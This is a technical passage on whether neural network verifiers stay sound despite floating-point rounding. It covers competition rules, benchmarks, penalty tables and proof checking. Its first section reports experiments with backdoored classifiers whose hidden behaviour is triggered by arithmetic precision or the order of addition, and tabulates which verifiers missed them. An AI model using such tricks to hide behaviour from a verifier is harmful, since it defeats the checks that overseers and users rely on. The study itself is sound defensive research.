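One test of existing verifiers used a digit classifier modified so that certain rounding effects trigger a hidden behaviour. Its accuracy is 98.11% normally and 0.11% when the behaviour is active. In two of the modified networks, the trigger depends on the precision of the arithmetic. In three others, it depends on the order of addition, and these three differ in how hard the behaviour is for a verifier to detect.

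They ran the order-sensitive networks in eight settings, covering every combination of two software libraries, a CPU or a GPU, and one or ten images at a time. The network that was easiest to detect misbehaved in five settings, the intermediate network in one, and the hardest to detect in none. With PyTorch on a GPU, the easiest-to-detect network's accuracy rose from 0.11% to 98.11% when it classified ten images at a time instead of one.

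They then asked each verifier to prove robustness for 100 images. In the table, "caught" means the verifier proved none of the images robust, and "missed" means it did not reliably detect the hidden behaviour. The last column gives results for the attack by Zombori and colleagues.

| Verifier | Precision | Order, easiest | Order, intermediate | Order, hardest | Solver attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
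| MIPVerify | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| MN-BaB | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| β-CROWN, 32-bit | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed | Not tested |
| β-CROWN, 64-bit | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| GCP-CROWN | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| DeepPoly | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| RefinePoly | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
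| DeepZ (zonotopes) | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| RefineZono (DeepZ with a solver) | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed | Solver error |

In most of the failures on the precision and order tests, the verifier's proofs are wrong only for the deployed network, since the real-number network behaves normally. The 32-bit version of β-CROWN is probably an exception. For precision, it was tested on a network that behaves normally in 32-bit arithmetic but misbehaves in 64-bit arithmetic. The 64-bit program computes the triggering sum exactly, so the real-number network misbehaves too, and the verifier's proofs were wrong even for that network.

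These results show that someone who supplies a network could hide harmful behaviour from a verifier, but not how often rounding changes the answer for an untampered network. Szász and colleagues do not offer a verifier that is sound for deployed networks, and they expect one would need strong assumptions about the hardware and software.

If completeness means only accepting every true property, as it does in logic, then completeness alone is easy to achieve for a deployed network. A program can search for a counterexample by running the deployed network and answer "holds" if it finds none. It accepts every true property, but also any false property whose counterexamples it misses.

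### Counterexamples close to the boundary

Rounding also makes it harder to judge a claimed violation. When tools disagree in the annual competition, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if the tool supplies a valid counterexample. They run the network on that input themselves and ignore any output values the tool reports.

In earlier years, the competition rules allowed a counterexample to miss the specification by a small tolerance, so a true property could be judged false. For example, suppose the property is that F(x) = 1.00005 − x is positive for all x in [0, 1]. It holds, because the minimum is 0.00005. But a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ would also admit x = 1.0001, where F is −0.00005. One tool could prove the original property while another returned x = 1.0001 as a counterexample, and both answers could count as correct.

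Ladner and colleagues describe the 2026 rule, which requires a counterexample's input to meet the specification with no tolerance. The organisers run the input on a CPU with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. If the output also meets the conditions for a violation exactly, the counterexample is correct. If the output meets them only to within 10⁻⁴, the organisers put the counterexample in a separate class. The tool that found it still gets full points, but they don't use it to penalise a tool that claims a proof.

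In the example, x = 1.0001 is now invalid, but x = 1 falls into the separate class because its output misses the threshold by only 0.00005. Two tools that give contradictory answers can therefore still both score, although the organisers no longer treat x = 1 as a confirmed violation.

Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. ONNX Runtime rounds too, so a borderline counterexample might pass in one version and fail in another. Fixing the version makes the competition's results reproducible, but they still depend on the software.

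### Benchmarks with known answers

Running the network can expose a false counterexample but not a false proof, which may go unnoticed if no other tool finds a violation. Two of the competition's benchmarks address this by using queries whose answers the designers know, at least in part.

The α,β-CROWN team designed SoundnessBench, the benchmark with hidden violations. Kaulen and colleagues note that in the 2025 version, every query had a violation, so a claimed proof probably indicated a bug. In the 2026 version, only some of the 60 queries had a planted violation, and five tools each received credit for 14 proofs.

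Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark uses 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, with between 2 and 100 variables. It turns each formula into a network with one hidden layer, much as in the NP-completeness proof by Katz and colleagues. A second output is positive whenever an input is not exactly 0 or 1, which rules out inputs such as 0.5 that passed the check in the original proof. A valid counterexample must keep this output at 0 or below, which leaves little room for rounding error. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and a new tool called Bright answered all 100 queries correctly.

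The table lists every tool that received penalties in the regular track in 2026. SobolBox, another entrant, searches for violations by sampling and optimisation.

| Tool | Penalised answers | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, including 661 answers on SafeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | SafeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | SafeNLP (54), MalBeWare (2), ACAS Xu (1), control systems (1) |
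| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | Distribution shifts (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These totals include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, so they do not measure unsoundness directly. The bug in Agate's counterexamples probably explains most of its total.

A lack of penalties is not strong evidence of soundness. SobolBox can answer "holds" when its search finds no violation, and its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". It still received credit for 204 proofs and incurred only two penalties.

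### Safer arithmetic and cheaper checks

Outward rounding keeps a verifier sound despite its own rounding errors, but it widens the bounds. In the earlier sum, the true answer is 1, but the interval [0, 2] is too wide to prove that the result is above 0.5. With a fixed number of digits, a verifier that rounds outwards may therefore lose completeness and have to answer "unknown" even after it has split every neuron. Using more digits would settle this query, but the arithmetic would be slower.

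PyRAT's developers claim that it accounts for floating-point errors, though their competition entries don't name the technique. In 2025, they claimed "floating-point soundness" without restriction, and PyRAT competed on a machine without a GPU. In 2026, they limited the claim to CPUs, but PyRAT competed on a machine with a GPU, so the claim doesn't cover any proofs computed on the GPU.

Another option is to change the arithmetic that the deployed network uses. Szász and colleagues point to earlier work on fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number with a set number of digits after the point. The rounding error then has a known limit that a verifier can include in its bounds. This could give a guarantee for the deployed network, but only if its users are willing to run it in fixed-point arithmetic.

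Testing can catch some errors with little effort. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the computed values lie within the verifier's bounds. A value outside the bounds reveals a mistake, but the check can miss errors that affect only other inputs.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also write out its reasoning as a formal proof for a separate program to check. Users then have to trust the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

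Elboher and colleagues describe Marabou's proofs in their 2025 paper on proofs for abstracted networks. Each proof is a tree that follows the case splits, and every leaf needs an argument that it contains no violation.

The proof for a single leaf can be very short. In the four-input example for β-CROWN, the verifier only has to specify that the two split constraints of the impossible case should be added, which gives the contradiction −0.2 ≥ 0. The checker can do this addition without any record of how the verifier found the combination. If it uses exact fractions, rounding errors in the verifier can't make it accept a false proof.

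β-CROWN's multipliers could serve as evidence of this kind. Any multiplier β of at least 0 gives a valid bound, so a checker could take the β that the verifier found in floating point and recompute the bound exactly. The proof would fail only if the exact bound turned out to be too low.

The proof tree may have exponentially many leaves, so storing them all can take a lot of memory even for a small network. The verifier also has to turn off any optimisation that the proof format does not support, which slows it down.

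One such optimisation is merging neurons to get a smaller network. Elboher and colleagues propose a proof in two parts, one showing that the property holds for the smaller network and the other that the smaller network over-approximates the original. Together, the two parts prove the property for the original network.

1. CORA shrinks the network, and the usual refinement loop runs with any verifier, without producing proofs.
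2. If the property holds for the smaller network, Marabou verifies it again and produces a proof. A separate procedure proves the over-approximation.
3. If either proof fails, the method restores some detail and continues the loop.

This avoids producing proofs for networks that turn out to be too imprecise. The final proof should also be shorter because the network is smaller, though the paper does not test this.

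The competition does not yet require proofs when a tool answers "holds", but Ladner and colleagues list such a requirement as a longer-term goal. The organisers could then reject a false proof even if no other tool had found a violation. But a proof about the real-number network would not show how the deployed program behaves unless it also accounted for the program's rounding and order of operations.
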